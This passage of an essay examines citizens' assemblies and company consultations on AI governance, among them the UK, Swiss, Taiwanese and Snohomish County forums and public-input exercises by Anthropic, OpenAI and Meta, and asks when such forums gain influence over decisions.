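The UK People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Connected by Data, the campaign group Davies works with, recruited 11 members of the public, who followed events held alongside the summit and made recommendations. Davies notes that many of the Belgian messages echoed the British findings, so panels in different countries can reach similar conclusions. Nobody was obliged to act on either panel's conclusions. No published study seems to have measured the British panel's effect on its members' efficacy, and no rule appears to have changed because of the panel.

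In November 2025 two Swiss universities held a four-day assembly of 40 people. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the assembly's 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The universities suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who did not feel familiar enough with AI. If they are right, low internal efficacy kept people out of a forum that might have raised it.

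The organisers corrected for some of this by selecting members to resemble the population in age, sex, education and political leaning, but most members already voted regularly. The survey covered whom people trusted with AI and what worried them, but not how much say they thought they had. Its results suggest that Swiss citizens have less reason to feel powerless than Americans do, since 42% had high trust in the Swiss authorities to develop and use AI responsibly and 16% distrusted them.

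### AI companies ask the public

An AI company can act on public advice without waiting for a parliament. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with a non-profit to collect principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic trained a model on these principles and that, in some areas, its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Participants proposed principles and voted on each other's online but did not discuss them, so the process was closer to a survey than a deliberative forum.

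The experimental model was not a product, but in 2024 Anthropic added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to those it used to train its Claude 3 models. The change was small, but its origin is clearer than that of most climate measures credited to assemblies, because the company said where the principle came from. Anthropic did not repeat the exercise when it rewrote the principles in January 2026. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote the new version, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

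In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it achieved far less than the company's reach would have allowed. In 2025, however, OpenAI compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people and reported some changes as a result.

Meta has held the largest company forums. In 2022, Meta and the Stanford centre brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries online to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality service. Two later forums on generative AI (systems that produce text and images) each drew more than 1,000 people, who considered questions such as how long chatbots should keep users' data. Landemore praises the method but describes the forums as one-off pilots and mentions no change to a product.

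None of these exercises seems to have measured efficacy. Any gain would also have a weaker basis than in a public forum, because a company can drop a principle as easily as it adopted it, and users cannot vote out its managers.

### Using AI to run a forum

Landemore now wants the companies to go much further. She suggests using their chatbots, several of which have around a billion users, to question people worldwide, then having the models draft a statement of what the public wants from AI. Forums where people talk to each other at a slower pace would then revise the draft. She accepts that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models' own values can differ sharply from those of most populations.

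Using AI to run forums may also put people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans who read about tasks in running a forum, such as recruiting members, checking facts and summarising opinions. The survey randomly described each task as done by a human or by AI. When AI did the task, people were less willing to take part, by 0.30 points or about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected the discussion to be worse, by about 0.22 standard deviations. They were especially wary of letting AI summarise arguments, which academics tend to see as one of its most promising uses.

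These effects were small on average but concentrated among people who see few benefits or large risks in AI. People with a favourable view of AI were about equally willing to join either kind of forum. Using AI to run a forum about AI could therefore discourage the people with the most objections from joining, and choosing members by age and education would not correct for their absence.

People who were interested in politics or enjoyed difficult thinking were more willing to join, but political efficacy did not predict willingness. This is a mildly encouraging sign that forums can reach people who feel powerless. However, the invitation was hypothetical. Far fewer people volunteer when they would have to give up two weekends, and efficacy may matter more in that case.

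People who have used AI in a forum are more positive. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews one study in which participants rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with a human one, and another in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome. Both studies covered only people who had taken part, so they don't show how many others would refuse an invitation.

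AI can also help residents follow conventional public meetings. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, built a tool that finds and summarises what people have said to the city councils of Ann Arbor and Seattle. After 72 residents used it, the share who felt their voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%. The study was small and had no control group, so this result is only suggestive. The councils had not become more responsive during the study, so some participants may have corrected an overly pessimistic view, while others may have gained false confidence.

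### What earlier forums had

Forums on earlier technologies were most influential when officials had a decision to make soon and had committed to listening. South Korea's president had promised to respect the forum's recommendation on the two reactors, and Ireland's climate assembly had a parliamentary committee to take up its proposals. The American forum on human enhancement had neither, and apparently changed nothing.

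Among the AI forums, only those in Taiwan and Snohomish County clearly took place before a decision that their sponsors had the power to make. The Belgian panel reported after the main law was settled, and the British and Swiss panels addressed governments in general. Even fewer sponsors had a duty to reply to recommendations. Snohomish's council comes closest, because observers expect it to give reasons for what it rejects, but it has not promised to accept anything. The companies could have carried out what people asked for but were not obliged to.

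A specific question also helped. South Korea's forum had a yes-or-no question, while the Belgian panel produced a vision. Detailed proposals also fared better in France, and some from Snohomish County were detailed enough to test. One group there suggested that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, though others preferred 5%.

No AI forum has had a right to refuse like the one communities in Canada and Finland had over nuclear waste. People who voted on data centres in November 2026 came much closer to having one, but they were voting on buildings and had not spent weekends studying the issue, as forum participants do.

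### Private companies

These conditions could still carry over to AI even though private companies make many of the most important decisions, because governments can regulate technology they don't own. Britain's GM maize was privately owned, but the government's conditions for growing it decided whether it was worth growing. Taiwan regulates which advertisements platforms may carry without owning any platform.

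Governments also have power as customers. A county that buys software can refuse a product that does not let a human make the final decision, and a supplier that wants the contract has to offer one that does. This would protect people who deal with the county, but not those whose employer or bank uses the same software.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that mini-publics, rather than individual consent buttons, should decide whether companies may collect and use people's data. Citizens could then help set the terms of the kind of law that Turow and colleagues wanted, though a legislature would still have to make the citizens' decisions binding.

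The public would probably support this kind of authority over companies, though not overwhelmingly. In the experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 14,239 people preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but government authority to company authority by only about three. On AI at work, they had no clear preference between government and company authority. People who distrusted their government wanted AI regulated just as much as people who trusted it, so a forum does not need to wait for trust to recover before proposing rules.

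These forums and consultations do not give citizens a say in what a company trains in its own laboratories. A national law could cover that too, but few governments host the leading developers, and this is a bigger obstacle to public influence than the companies' private ownership.

### Speed

Members of the Swiss assembly wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Taiwan's forum lasted an afternoon and the Swiss assembly four days, but recruiting members and getting a government to respond take much longer. In Snohomish, roughly eleven months passed between the first reports on local governments' use of ChatGPT and the day the assembly presented its recommendations.

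The essay *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are poorly suited to investigating technical failures or managing emergencies, which need specialists who can act quickly. They are better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. Canada's dialogue on nuclear waste took a similar approach.

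But governments can easily praise a statement of values and then do nothing, as the Belgian panel may have found. An assembly needs to turn its values into rules that still make sense when the software changes. For example, a rule that a person must review every refused benefit claim is more useful than a list of approved models, because it applies to whatever system the welfare office buys next year.

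A standing body can also revise its advice. In 2026 the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reported a call for a permanent assembly on AI and society in Britain. Tang says that Taiwan's ministry now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk and invites people harmed by those AI systems. These assemblies have much to decide. Focus Taiwan reports that the general AI law Taiwan passed in December 2025 sets out seven principles but does not explain how to enforce them.

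### No single site or licence

A community can stop a nuclear repository by refusing to host it, but nobody can stop AI by refusing one building. Most AI systems also reach the public without a licence that a forum could oppose. Organisers can still link forums to smaller decisions that somebody has to make.

A data centre permit is the clearest example. It involves a specific site, a developer who needs permission, and a public body that can refuse it. A local forum could study the electricity and water needed, then advise the council or voters before they decide. Snohomish's pause would allow time for such a forum. But, as with Ohio's bans, refusing a permit would do little about the AI already in use locally.

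Public purchases come closer to everyday uses of AI. A police force could ask a citizens' jury whether to buy facial recognition, and under what conditions, before it signs a contract. The jury would have a yes-or-no question to answer, and the force could still decide not to buy. The timing would also be better than in Snohomish, where assembly members found that the county already used many of the tools.

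A regulator's rule has the widest reach because it can bind every company in a market. American agencies must usually invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. A mini-public could submit its report as a comment and gain a right to an answer without any new law. The NTIA had no such duty in its consultation because it was gathering views for a report. An agency proposing a rule could still reject the mini-public's advice if it gave adequate reasons, and a government that does not want to regulate AI may never propose a rule.

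How fast companies develop the most advanced models is the hardest decision to make through public forums, because no country controls it alone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the problem to a hunt that succeeds only if everyone stays at their post. Laboratories and governments would do better to slow down together, but each fears that the others will race ahead. Landemore and Tang argue that a global citizens' assembly, independent of both, could help give them the confidence to hold back.

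The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants the United Nations to include citizen deliberation in its discussions on AI. No government is yet bound to act on the results, which is also the weakness of the planned global assembly on genome editing.

Ireland may become the first country to hold a national citizens' assembly on AI with a parliamentary sponsor. A parliamentary committee recommended one in its first report on AI, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee did so again in June. The repeated request suggests that ministers are in no hurry. If they agree, the committee could take up the assembly's recommendations, as another committee did for climate change. Researchers could also run the three rounds of efficacy surveys that no climate assembly or AI forum seems to have had.
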